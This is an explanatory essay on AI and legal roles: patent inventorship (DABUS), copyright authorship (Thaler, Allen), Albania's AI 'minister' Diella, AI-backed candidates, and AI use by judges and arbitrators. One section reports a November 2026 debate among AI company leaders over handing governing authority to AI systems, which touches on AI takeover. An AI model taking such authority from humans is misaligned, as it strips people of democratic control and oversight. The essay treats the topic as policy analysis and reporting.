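| Germany, June 2024 | Thaler is the inventor, and DABUS created the invention | Refused |
| Germany, June 2024 | Thaler is the inventor, and prompted DABUS to generate the invention | Accepted |
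| Switzerland, June 2025 | Thaler is the inventor | Accepted |
| England, September 2025 | Thaler is the inventor, but DABUS conceived the inventions autonomously | Refused |
| European Patent Office, February 2026 | Thaler is the inventor, but DABUS conceived the invention independently | Refused |
| European Patent Office, February 2026 | Thaler is the inventor, and caused DABUS to conceive the invention (two versions) | Refused |
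| European Patent Office, February 2026 | The German wording that succeeded in 2024 | Refused |
| European Patent Office, February 2026 | Thaler is the inventor | Too late to consider |

The European board accepted that applicants can patent inventions developed with AI, and that some human will normally have contributed enough to be named as inventor. It objected that Thaler's statements contradicted each other. If DABUS had conceived the container and recognised that it was new, then DABUS had done the core work of an inventor, and the board could not tell whom Thaler meant to designate. The German wording failed before the board partly because the European and German forms differ. The European form is for applicants who are not the sole inventor, whereas the German form also serves applicants who are, and Thaler had stated on the German form that the inventor was the applicant.

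Naming Thaler as the inventor without explanation would apparently have solved the problem, but he offered this only in January 2026, about three weeks before the hearing. An official had earlier invited him twice to file a new version, and he had declined. He told the board that he had explained DABUS's role to avoid ambiguity and because many countries treat a false claim to be an inventor as a crime.

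In 2021 the European Patent Office responded to Thaler's complaint about fairness by saying that an applicant may explain in the application how the invention came about. The 2026 decision limits that option, because an applicant may credit an AI system only to the extent that a human still appears to be the inventor. CMS's *DABUS at the European Patent Office*, a law firm's note on the case, advises applicants to name a human clearly and add no commentary that contradicts this.

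Thaler's complaint has merit, although his opponents could reply that he caused his own difficulty by insisting that he had invented nothing when courts were willing to treat him as an inventor. The food container and the AI system were the same throughout, so the result depended mostly on how he described his role. An applicant who used DABUS in the same way and did not mention it would have had no trouble with the form.

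### Conception and the US guidance

US law sets a stricter test for inventorship than German or Swiss law. An inventor must have contributed to the *conception* of the invention, meaning the formation of a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working thing. Wanting a particular result or carrying out steps that need only ordinary skill is not conception. *Thaler v. Vidal* did not settle how this test applies to a person who uses AI, because Thaler maintained that he had contributed nothing to conception.

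The US Patent and Trademark Office has tried two approaches. Its February 2024 guidance borrowed the courts' test for whether a person contributed enough to count as a joint inventor. Under the guidance, a human using AI had to have contributed significantly to each *claim*, one of the numbered statements that define what a patent covers.

The office replaced that guidance in November 2025. 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on a warning from the US law firm Nixon Peabody, explains that the new version treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment or other software. Examiners no longer have to compare the human's contribution with the AI's, and instead determine whether the human conceived the invention.

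This is probably more generous to inventors in routine cases, but when the AI system supplies the central idea, calling it a tool does not show that the human conceived anything. In Nixon Peabody's example, a scientist who gives an AI system genetic data from particular cancer patients and tells it to find genes that meet specified conditions has a good claim to be the inventor, since the system is carrying out the scientist's plan. A scientist who asks it to search all available cancer data for possible treatments has supplied little more than a goal, and would need to show creative work afterwards, such as selecting or testing the results.

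The same person might therefore be an inventor in Switzerland but not in the United States. Thaler says he gave DABUS only general training and set it no problem, and his main later contribution was to recognise what it had produced. That satisfied the Swiss judges, but an American court might decide that he had received a finished idea rather than conceived one. No court has yet tested the comparison. The US patent office's guidance does not bind judges, and no US court had ruled on it by November 2026.

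### What happens when the name is wrong

Patent offices seldom investigate who invented something. Under its rules, the European Patent Office "shall not verify the accuracy of the designation". The German court explained that the German office is not, in principle, responsible for checking an inventor's name either, and that a mistake has no direct effect on the application.

Suppose a chemist at a paint company asks an AI system for a coating that keeps barnacles off ships. The system proposes an unexpected formula, a technician mixes it, and it works. The company applies for patents in Europe and the United States and names the chemist as the inventor. European examiners will check whether the coating is new and not obvious, but not whose idea it was. The chemist may be the inventor under the German court's reasoning but has a much weaker claim under the American test. That weakness would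 not be apparent from the application itself.

A human inventor whom the applicant left out has a reason to object. German law lets someone who claims to be the true inventor demand the right to the patent and a correction of the named inventor. An AI system can demand neither, so when a human takes credit for its work, nobody loses a right or is likely to complain. The main threat to the patent is a competitor who wants to invalidate it.

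Naming the wrong inventors can invalidate a patent, as a US case that did not involve AI shows. Fortress Iron sued Digger Specialties over a deck-railing product. According to Baker Botts' *Patent Invalidity Due to Incorrect Inventorship*, Fortress's patents originally named its owner and an employee as the inventors. Fortress later acknowledged that two people who worked for a supplier were also inventors. It added one of them through the patent office but could not find the other. In April 2026 the Federal Circuit held that a patent with the wrong inventors is invalid if its owner cannot correct the error, and Fortress lost its patents, as Bloomberg Law's *Inventorship Issue Dooms Railing Patents at Federal Circuit* (2026) reported.

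A US patent's list of inventors can be corrected only if there is a person to add. IPWatchdog's *Correcting the Uncorrectable* (2026) argues that companies using AI may be unable to meet this requirement, because their records can show plenty of human activity without showing that any particular person conceived the invention. The patent law firm Volpe Koenig points out that recognising AI systems as joint inventors would make matters worse, because patents that left them out would lack a true inventor and the law would not let the owners add an AI system's name. Under current law an AI system is not an inventor, so leaving it out is not in itself an error, and the danger lies in patent claims that no human conceived.

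Nixon Peabody warns that one claim without a human inventor might invalidate a whole patent, including the claims that humans invented. Law firms that warn of this risk are extending the reasoning in the Fortress case, which concerned a missing human inventor, to a situation the court did not consider. No court appears to have invalidated a patent because an AI system conceived the invention. Defendants may raise this defence more often, since they can demand documents in patent lawsuits, and a saved conversation with a public AI tool could show that a named inventor had asked only for a result.

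US law also requires inventors to swear that they believe themselves to be the original inventors, and lying in that statement can be a crime. An honest mistake is not a lie, because the oath concerns what the inventor believes. The legal test is still uncertain, so many people who rely heavily on AI could sincerely believe that they qualify. Thaler could not have sworn this sincerely, because he had told patent offices around the world that DABUS did the inventing.

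Companies can reduce the risk by keeping records of who decided what. Nixon Peabody recommends asking inventors whether they used AI, keeping the prompts, and making sure at least one human contributed to every claim. In *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build*, Atamewan (2026) argues that buyers should treat doubt about who invented something as a separate risk when pricing a patent. If a company cannot identify a human inventor, it can keep the invention as a trade secret instead. Trade secret protection does not require the company to name an inventor, but it lasts only while the invention stays secret.

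## Authors in copyright law

*Copyright* lets the author of a book, picture or piece of music control who may copy it. Unlike a patent, it arises as soon as someone creates the work, without an application. American authors register with the US Copyright Office mainly because they generally cannot sue a copier until they do. Applicants must name the author on the registration form, and Stephen Thaler, who had named his AI system DABUS as an inventor, listed another of his systems.

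### Thaler v. Perlmutter

Thaler applied on 19 May 2019 to register a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", according to the appeal court's opinion in *Thaler v. Perlmutter, No. 23-5233 (D.C. Cir. 2025)*, reproduced by Justia (2025). He listed the author as the "Creativity Machine", an AI system he had built, and himself only as the owner. In the space for describing the author's contribution, he wrote that a machine had created the artwork autonomously.

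The Copyright Office refused to register the picture because no human being had created it. Thaler twice asked for reconsideration, each time confirming that an AI system had generated the work on its own, and the office refused both times. It had cited an 1884 Supreme Court decision about photographs, but Thaler argued that rulings "from the Gilded Age" could not settle a question about computers. He also argued that the human-authorship rule was unconstitutional.

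Thaler then sued Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office. In 2023 a federal district court in Washington called human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright" and ruled against him. Thaler had by then also argued that he had instructed and directed the machine himself, but the court would not consider this because he had claimed from the start that the machine made the work alone.

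The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the refusal on 18 March 2025. The Copyright Act does not define "author", so the judges looked at how Congress used the word throughout the Act.

| What the Copyright Act provides | Why the court thought it did not fit a machine |
|---|---|
| The author owns the copyright from the start | A machine cannot own property |
| Copyright lasts for the author's life plus 70 years | A machine does not have a life in this sense |
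| A dead author's spouse, children or grandchildren can exercise certain rights | A machine has no family |
| An owner who transfers a copyright must sign a document | A machine has no legal capacity to sign |
| Unpublished works have protection whatever the author's nationality or home country | A machine has neither |
| Joint authors intend to merge their contributions into one work | A machine does not intend anything |

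The Act's references to machines, by contrast, all concern tools that somebody owns, maintains or repairs.

Judge Millett, who wrote the opinion, acknowledged that none of these provisions is decisive by itself. An author need not have children, and copyright protected books by married women in the nineteenth century even though the law barred them from owning the copyright. But she thought that the provisions together required an author to be human. As with inventors, legal personhood alone would therefore not qualify an AI system as an author.

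The judges also relied on the history of the word "author". The Copyright Office first discussed computer authorship in 1966 and wrote down its human-authorship rule in 1973, so they inferred that Congress had adopted the rule when it passed the current Act in 1976. A commission that Congress had set up to study the subject reported in 1978 that a computer was "an inert instrument", like a camera or a typewriter, which could do only what someone directed it to. That description suits the computers of the 1970s better than a system that produces a picture nobody described, but the court's reading of the Act does not depend on that description. Millett left the harder cases to Congress, giving Data, the android in *Star Trek*, as an example of a machine that might one day call for a different rule.

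### Why a company can be an author

Thaler's best argument relied on the *work-made-for-hire* rule, which treats an employer as the author of what its employees create in their jobs. A film studio can therefore be an author without being human. Thaler argued that the Creativity Machine was in effect his employee, which would make him the author of its picture.

The court answered that the Act lets an employer be "considered the author", which is different from being one. The law treats the employer as the author as soon as a human creates the work, so if no human has created anything, the employer has no authorship to take over. Thaler's claim to DABUS's inventions had failed for a similar reason.

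In his reply brief of April 2024, extracted on Law360 (2024), Thaler pointed out that a copyright application naming a company or a government as the author does not have to identify any human who contributed. The court did not discuss this practical difficulty. A patent application must identify the human contributors, but a company registering the copyright in its own brochure can apparently name itself alone. The law still requires that a human wrote the brochure, but the certificate would not show who.

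Thaler asked the Supreme Court whether copyright could cover AI output "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person" (Artificial Inventor Project, *Thaler v Perlmutter*). The Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, without comment (Bomboy 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The Solicitor General, who represents the government there, had advised the Court not to take the case. IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026) notes that groups on both sides of the debate had wanted the Court to clarify the law.

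A refusal to hear a case does not endorse the lower court's decision, so other appeals courts could still disagree with the D.C. Circuit, though they seem unlikely to. The Seventh Circuit held in a case about a wildflower garden that authors must be human, and the Ninth Circuit rejected a copyright claim brought on behalf of a monkey.

### How much a human must contribute

Because Thaler had claimed no human contribution, the D.C. Circuit did not have to decide how much copyright requires, and Millett declined to say. She stressed that people can copyright works they make with AI.

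The Copyright Office tried to draw the line between human and AI authorship in a January 2025 report, after receiving more than 10,000 public comments. *Copyrighting AI and Art* (IP & Media Law Updates, 2026), a law firm's article, summarises the result. Authors who use AI as an assisting tool keep their copyright, but nobody can claim copyright in purely AI-generated material. The office decides cases in between on their facts, but it does not accept prompts alone as authorship, because they "essentially function as instructions that convey unprotectable ideas" and the person writing them cannot predict the output.

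This reasoning comes from older cases about people who had others do the work. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a court filing, cites the case of a home builder who gave a designer a thumbnail sketch of the floor plan he wanted and approved the finished drawings. The court held that he was not their author because he had contributed only ideas. In another case, a man gave a printer maps and specific directions for combining them, and the printer did little more than transcribe. The man could be the author even though he had not operated the press. The question for an AI image is therefore whether the user's instructions are more like the builder's sketch or the directions for combining the maps.

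People are more likely to get copyright protection for arranging or editing AI output than for prompting alone. In 2023 the US Copyright Office registered the text of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* and its creator's selection and arrangement of the pictures, but not the AI-generated pictures. In January 2025 it registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, whose maker had repeatedly marked parts of an image and had AI software fill them in again. That registration covers the selection and arrangement of the parts. By January 2026 the office had registered thousands of works made using AI.

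### Allen's 624 prompts

Jason Allen, whose *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won first place in the digital art competition at the 2022 Colorado State Fair, is pressing hardest for more copyright protection. He told the Copyright Office that he had entered prompts "at least 624 times" into Midjourney, an AI image generator that returned four images each time. Allen eventually chose one, generated variations on it and chose again. He then corrected details in Photoshop and increased the resolution with other software. He would not give the office his prompts, only a general description of them.

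The examiner accepted that Allen's edits had added some creative authorship, and offered to register the picture if he *disclaimed* (excluded from his claim) the part that Midjourney had made. Allen declined because he wanted the copyright in the whole picture, and the office then refused to register it. He sued in Colorado in September 2024.

Allen cites his 624 prompts as evidence of effort and judgment, and compares himself to a photographer, who holds the copyright in a picture even when chance helped to make it. The US Copyright Office replies that someone who controlled the result would not have needed hundreds of attempts, and that Midjourney's training data and the random noise it starts from determined most of the picture's appearance.

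Neither position is fully convincing. A wildlife photographer may take 600 shots of a heron to get one good one and still be its author. But the photographer chose where to stand, which lens to use and when to press the shutter, and those choices are visible in the picture. Allen needs to show that his wording determined the details of his picture in a similar way, which is difficult while he keeps the wording secret.

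Both sides had finished their written arguments by spring 2026, and the case was still pending on 7 July, when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) appeared. A win for Allen might not settle much, because he sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside unreasonable decisions by federal agencies. A judge could simply tell the office to examine his contribution more carefully.

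Ankit Sahni may have a stronger case. He photographed a sunset over a building and had AI software redraw it in the style of van Gogh's *Starry Night*. The Copyright Office refused to register the result, and he sued in California on 8 May 2026. His own photograph is visible in the finished image, so it is harder to say what he ought to disclaim.

### China and Britain

A Chinese court has already accepted roughly what Allen is asking for. In *Li v. Liu*, decided in November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court considered a picture of a young woman that the plaintiff had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion and a blogger had used without permission. The court held that the plaintiff was the author, because his choice of prompts and settings reflected his own aesthetic judgment, and ordered the blogger to apologise and pay 500 yuan. It also held that an AI model cannot be an author.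 The Chinese and American authorities agree that the author must be human, but the Beijing court required a much smaller human contribution.

British law protects some works that have no human author. Under section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of a "computer-generated" work is whoever made the arrangements necessary for its creation. Protection lasts 50 years from the year the work was made, whereas ordinary copyright lasts 70 years after the author's death. Thaler would have had a reasonable argument under this rule, since he built and ran the Creativity Machine, and he would not have had to claim to have created the picture.

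British courts have hardly ever applied the rule, and lawyers doubt that it still works. Copyright in a picture or text requires originality, which courts now look for in the author's own creative choices, and a work without a human author involves no such choices. In a consultation opened in December 2024, the British government said it would prefer to abolish the protection unless respondents showed it was useful.

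### Works that nobody owns

If no human contributed enough to a picture, American law gives it no copyright, and anyone may copy it. A company can protect an invention it cannot patent by keeping it secret, but this does not work for a novel or a poster, which earns money only when people see it.

The lack of copyright in text written entirely by AI gives publishers a reason to keep humans at work. If a publisher released a series of detective novels that AI wrote from one-line prompts, a rival could reprint them a week later at half the price. If an editor had rewritten the chapters and chosen their order, the publisher would own the copyright in at least the editor's contribution. The reason is weaker for writing that nobody would bother to copy, such as a shop's product descriptions.

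The incentive also depends on somebody finding out that AI was used. The Copyright Office examines about half a million applications a year and relies on what applicants tell it. Allen's application named him as the sole author and did not mention AI. The office learned that he had used Midjourney only because his prize had made the national news. It registered *Zarya of the Dawn* before it learned from the artist's social media posts that AI had generated the pictures.

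These cases are poor evidence of deliberate concealment. Both artists applied in 2022, before the office published its guidance on AI in March 2023, and both had discussed their use of AI in public. They also do not show how often applicants omit their use of AI today. The office counts thousands of registrations, but these include only the ones it knows about.

An applicant who hides AI use and obtains a registration certificate benefits from a presumption that the copyright is valid and that the facts on the certificate are true. An accused copier would have to prove otherwise. But if the owner sues, the other side can demand drafts and chat logs that may reveal the AI use. In 2023 a federal court in New Mexico invalidated a registration because the claimant had knowingly failed to exclude material that someone else had created, and a court could treat undisclosed AI material the same way.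 The risk is much greater for a successful novel than for a brochure, because brochures rarely lead to lawsuits.

Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a commentary on the appeal court's decision, predicts that the human-authorship requirement will have little practical effect, because people will simply name whoever used the AI. Millett's opinion gives this some support by describing the author of an AI-assisted work as "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence". Thaler fitted that description and might have done better if he had claimed authorship from the start. But Allen named himself as the author, and the Copyright Office still refused registration once it knew how he had made the picture.

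## Ministers, candidates and other public offices

A human can stand for office and promise to do whatever an AI system recommends, and the AI "candidates" of recent years have all needed such a person. Albania's AI "minister" likewise depends on the country's prime minister.

### Qualifications written for humans

Few constitutions mention AI or state that a president or minister must be human, but their other requirements exclude software. The US Constitution, for example, requires a president to be a natural-born citizen who is at least 35 and has lived in the country for 14 years.

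Age is the weakest of these obstacles, since a program written in 1985 is already over 35. The residence requirement is harder to meet, because a program can run on servers in several countries without residing in any of them. Citizenship is the main barrier, because Americans acquire it by birth or naturalisation, and only human beings can do either. A government could give software the title of citizen, as Saudi Arabia did with the robot Sophia, but a court would probably not accept that this met a constitutional requirement.

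Many elected offices also require candidates to be eligible to vote. In Wyoming, a candidate for mayor must be a "qualified elector", which means a citizen of voting age who lives in the area. An AI system that cannot register to vote therefore cannot run, even though the rule on candidates does not mention humans.

The oath matters most for appointed posts. The US Constitution sets no age or citizenship requirement for cabinet secretaries, but it requires every executive officer to swear or affirm support for it. British MPs cannot vote in the House of Commons until they swear or affirm allegiance to the monarch. An oath is a promise, and software cannot be punished or shamed for breaking one, even if a machine can play the words.

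Legal personhood would not remove these obstacles. Companies have been legal persons for centuries, yet they cannot vote or sit in a parliament. US federal courts treat a company as a citizen of a state when deciding which court should hear its lawsuits, but a company cannot be president. Many of the rules on public office are also in constitutions, which makes them harder to change than the rules on company directors.

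### Albania's virtual minister

Albania's constitution lets anyone eligible for election to parliament become a minister, and members of parliament must be adult citizens. On 11 September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, nonetheless presented a cabinet that included an AI system called Diella.

Diella had started in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's online portal, where it helped people find public services. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed it using OpenAI's technology. Rama now put it in charge of public procurement, the process by which the state chooses its suppliers. He promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025).

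The legal documents, however, gave Diella no duties of its own. President Bajram Begaj's decree of 12 September appointed Rama as prime minister, and its second article made him responsible for creating and running the virtual minister. A decree of 15 September, which appointed the rest of the cabinet, contained another sentence about the virtual minister. Rama was therefore legally responsible for Diella from the start.

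This even affected who could speak in parliament. On 18 September the government played a video in which Diella's avatar, a woman in traditional costume, addressed the members. Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* reports that Rama used his own speaking time for it and explained that the decree had made Diella part of his responsibilities. The script had the avatar complain that "Some have called me 'unconstitutional' because I am not a human being", according to Channels TV's *‘I’m Not Here To Replace People,’ Albania’s AI Minister Speaks To Parliament*. Opposition members shouted and banged their desks, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes.

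### The Constitutional Court's ruling

Thirty-nine members of the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the parts of the two decrees that concerned Diella. They argued that the president had created a new kind of ministry, given the prime minister a responsibility with no basis in the constitution or in statute, and bypassed the safeguards for appointing a minister. The party also objected more broadly that an algorithm cannot take responsibility for its choices, according to Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI, ended up*.

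On 8 October 2026 a majority of the Constitutional Court's judges rejected the request without deciding whether an AI system may be a minister. According to the court's announcement, printed by the newspaper Epoka e Re in *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026), they considered three of the court's powers and found that none applied.

| The court's power | Why it did not apply |
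|---|---|
| To review general rules made by public bodies | The wording affected only the prime minister and created no new powers or structures |
| To settle disputes between branches of government over their powers | The 39 members were not a party to such a dispute, and it did not directly harm them |
| To review whether the holder of a constitutional office is eligible | The decrees did not concern an actual holder of such an office, whatever words they used |

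The court published its full reasons on 9 November. It described the virtual minister, Diella, as a bodiless AI program with no legal capacity or rights, according to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). The constitution's rules on eligibility and on holding incompatible posts therefore did not apply to it. Diella was also not a ministry, because it had no staff structure, property or legal responsibility. The court regarded it as a tool for processing data in public tenders and considered creating such a platform to be within the prime minister's powers, as 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026) reports.

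Oddly, Diella was so far from qualifying as a minister that the judges found no appointment to annul, so the government could go on calling it one. If Rama had appointed a 17-year-old, a court could in principle have examined the minister's eligibility. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck out the provisions as unconstitutional. Their position has some merit, because ordinary Albanians see Diella's picture beside the prime minister's on the government's website and cannot be expected to know that the title has no legal content.

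The opposition did get an important principle from the court, which held that using a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers, or change who is accountable for them. If Diella chose the winner of a tender without a decision by an official authorised to award it, a losing bidder could argue that the award was invalid. The ruling would be less useful if an authorised official had signed whatever Diella recommended, because that official would have exercised the power, at least on paper.

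### The actor whose face Diella uses

Diella's face and voice belong to Anila Bisha, an Albanian actor. In December 2024, she signed a contract that let the government use them for one year for the assistant on e-Albania. Shehu recounts in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (2026) that Bisha learned of Diella's promotion to minister while watching the presentation of the new cabinet at home. People have since called Bisha "Minister Diella" in public.

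In February 2026 Bisha confirmed that she was suing the Council of Ministers, AKSHI, the company involved in producing the avatar, and Rama. She is seeking €1 million in damages and has asked the Administrative Court to stop the use of her image and voice until it rules. She also described the suit as an attempt to block Diella as a minister, according to Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026). The government called the claim unfounded but said it was ready to defend itself in court. The case was still undecided when the Constitutional Court was considering the opposition's challenge.

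Elton Peppo, a law professor at the University of Tirana, told Shehu that the case is mainly about personal data. Albanian law follows EU standards, under which a person's face and voice are personal data, so using them for longer than agreed or for another purpose would be a breach. Bisha does not need to prove anything about who may be a minister, and unlike the 39 politicians, she can claim a clear personal injury. Even if she won completely, the government might only have to give Diella a new face, which would not affect Diella's work in procurement.

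### The agency and the tenders

In December 2025 a special anti-corruption court put AKSHI's director and deputy director under house arrest. Prosecutors accuse them of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. Prosecutors also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped in 2025 and threatened with death unless he dropped appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders.

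By August 2026 authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles and money, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which summarises an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of journalists. Prosecutors had charged both officials and two technology company owners but had not indicted anyone. The tenders under suspicion did not include Diella's development.

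The allegations matter even if Diella itself has not been corrupted. Rama argued that an AI minister could not be bribed or threatened, but the people who run it can be. An official who wanted a particular company to win could change the system's instructions, alter the data it receives, or write the tender's requirements so that only that company met them. The third method would work even if Diella scored every bid correctly.

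There is little evidence that Diella has decided anything. IntelliNews reported in August 2026 that the government had not fully explained how it would oversee tenders, although it had promised that Diella's decisions would be auditable. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, told Shehu there was no public evidence that the chatbot had begun making decisions on its own.

The main evidence on the other side is a December 2025 analysis by experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute. According to the news site Charter97, they credited Diella with making procurement decisions more efficient and impartial, but called Albania's overall compliance with EU standards "problematic". Their finding is compatible with the court's description of Diella as a data-processing tool, since such a tool could help officials compare bids. But three months is a short time to show that procurement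 has become more impartial, and better decisions by officials would not show that the software had made any of them.

### Humans who stood for AI systems

In 2024 Victor Miller, a resident of Cheyenne, Wyoming, ran for mayor, promising that a chatbot would make all his decisions. He called it VIC, short for Virtual Integrated Citizen, and built it with OpenAI's software. Wyoming's secretary of state objected that VIC could not be a candidate because it was not a qualified elector. Miller was qualified, and local officials put him on the ballot. OpenAI shut down the chatbot for breaking the company's rules on political campaigning, and Miller made another. In the August primary he received 327 of about 11,000 votes.

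Steve Endacott, a businessman who chaired an AI company, stood for the British Parliament in Brighton Pavilion that July as "AI Steve". An AI avatar discussed policy with voters online, and Endacott promised to vote in Parliament according to the views that the avatar and a panel of local people gathered. Endacott himself was the legal candidate and would have been the MP. He came last, with 179 votes.

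In Colombia's congressional elections of March 2026, an AI-generated campaigner called Gaitana IA sought votes for seats reserved for Indigenous peoples. Here too the registered candidates were human, and a human would have taken any seat the campaign won.

None of these campaigns needed an exception to the rules. Officials checked whether the human candidate was eligible and left voters to judge how that person planned to make decisions. Very few voters in Cheyenne or Brighton were persuaded, but two small campaigns by little-known outsiders are a poor guide to how the public would respond to a well-known politician who made the same promise.

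The promise is also hard to enforce. If VIC had recommended that Mayor Miller close a swimming pool and he had kept it open, no court would have made him close it. In Britain, a 1947 House of Commons resolution condemns contracts with outside bodies that limit an MP's freedom to speak and act in Parliament. Endacott's promise to his voters was not a contract, but a binding agreement to vote as a software company's system directed could well have broken the rule. An officeholder is therefore legally free to ignore the AI system, though voters who elected them to obey it might not forgive them for ignoring it.

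The AI systems in these campaigns also depended on their suppliers. OpenAI could disable Miller's chatbot in the middle of an election, and a supplier could do the same to one advising a serving mayor. A company that changed the underlying model might change the mayor's policies without knowing it.

### An adviser to the Emirati cabinet

The United Arab Emirates avoided eligibility rules by giving an AI system an advisory role without a vote. In June 2025 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. The system would also advise the Ministerial Development Council, which prepares much of the cabinet's work, and the boards of federal bodies and state companies. Its role is to analyse proposed decisions and give technical advice.

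The plan resembles the observer's seat that Aiden Insight received on an Abu Dhabi company's board. Diella is called a minister, but it covers only one area of policy, and its role there is unclear. The Emirati adviser has a lesser title but possibly more influence, because it could affect anything the cabinet discusses and officials may simply approve its advice. Since it holds no office, there is no appointment to challenge.

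### The November 2026 dispute over handing power to AI

In late November 2026 the heads of several AI companies argued in public about whether humans should ever give governing power to AI. The argument started with Mills's Axios report, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (2026). Citing people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic, Mills wrote that some employees agreed that humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often argued for human control.

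Mills also collected Amodei's earlier remarks. In a February interview, Amodei had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. A 2024 essay by Amodei described a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think humans should be rewarded for, a judgment that might derive from human values. But he had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

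The case for handing decisions to AI is similar to the case for self-driving cars. If an AI system prevents disasters or cures diseases more reliably than any person, then more people die when a human has to decide. Critics told Mills that accepting this argument is a first step towards losing free will. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have "the agency over the future", and at a conference that month he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

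Amodei answered the same day. According to Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He compared AI rule to autocracy, which he said would be wrong even if it made decisions faster, and argued that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. Axios stood by its report, and Amodei's post did not address his previous remarks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

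His main defence was that the report had confused governing a society with completing a task. He opposes letting AI govern, but thinks it "clearly desirable in many cases" to let AI systems drive cars, design cancer drugs or write software from start to finish, according to a second Axios article, Mills's *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026). He accepted that companies might need to slow or stop some uses, such as having AI systems build more powerful ones without enough human supervision. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him, according to Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026).

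Amodei and his critics all say that humans should rule, so they are closer on that question than the headlines suggested. They disagree about which decisions count as ruling. Amodei's distinction is clear for a cancer drug but much less so for Diella's intended job. Software could handle the whole task of choosing who builds a new road, but that choice is also a use of state power, paid for with taxes and open to challenge in court. The same is true of granting a building permit or setting a benefit payment. Wang's and Altman's objections to a "handover" do not settle such cases either, because a government could automate these decisions one at a time without announcing a handover.

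## Judges, arbitrators, officials and licensed professionals

Because an official can hold a post and still let software do the work, some laws restrict how the holder reaches a decision or who may provide a service, as well as who may hold the post. The remedies for breaking these laws range from annulling the decision to fining the company that supplied the software.

### Judges

AI systems cannot become judges, for much the same reasons they cannot become ministers. US federal judges, for example, must take an oath, as cabinet secretaries do. It is less clear how much of a judgment a human judge may leave to software.

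A recital in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 allows AI tools to support judges, but the "final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before an EU law's articles, help courts interpret the law but do not create duties. The Act's binding rules treat most AI systems meant to help judges interpret facts or apply the law as high-risk. Makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them, and courts using them must assign competent staff to do so. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them. A company that breaches them risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act does not provide for annulling a judgment when the judge relied too heavily on AI, so the losing party would have to appeal under national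 law.

In January 2023 a Colombian appeal judge ruled in favour of an autistic boy whose mother had asked the courts to stop a health insurer from charging fees for his treatment. The judgment included answers copied from ChatGPT. Colombia's Constitutional Court (Corte Constitucional) examined in *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024) whether a judge or a program had decided the case, and whether the software might have invented the reasons.

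The Constitutional Court found no breach of the right to due process, because the judge had used ChatGPT only after deciding the case and giving reasons. It relied on the order of the written judgment, in which the judge stated a position, identified the constitutional rules and a matching precedent, and then concluded that the fees kept the boy from getting care. The judge announced the questions for ChatGPT and copied out its answers only after that.

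This is weak evidence of how the judge reached the decision, because a judge who consulted ChatGPT first could write up the case in the same order. The court did find that the judge had not been fully transparent or responsible in using the tool, though the judge had kept the family's personal data out of it.

The judgment therefore remained valid, though the court changed the orders on the boy's transport and fees for reasons unrelated to AI. The court set out twelve principles for judges who use AI, including human control and a ban on substituting AI for human reasoning, and gave the judiciary's governing council four months to publish a guide. The court's reasoning implies that a judge who let ChatGPT choose the outcome would have usurped the court's function, which could invalidate the judgment.

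### Arbitrators

In *arbitration*, the parties to a dispute agree to let a private decision-maker settle it instead of a court. The arbitrator's decision, called an *award*, is binding, and courts usually enforce it without checking whether it is right.

Article 1450 of the French Code of Civil Procedure allows only a natural person in full possession of their legal rights to be an arbitrator. If a contract names a company as arbitrator, the company may only organise the arbitration. A French court can annul an award made by an improperly constituted tribunal. The code does not extend article 1450 to international arbitration, so the bar on AI arbitrators is clearest in domestic cases.

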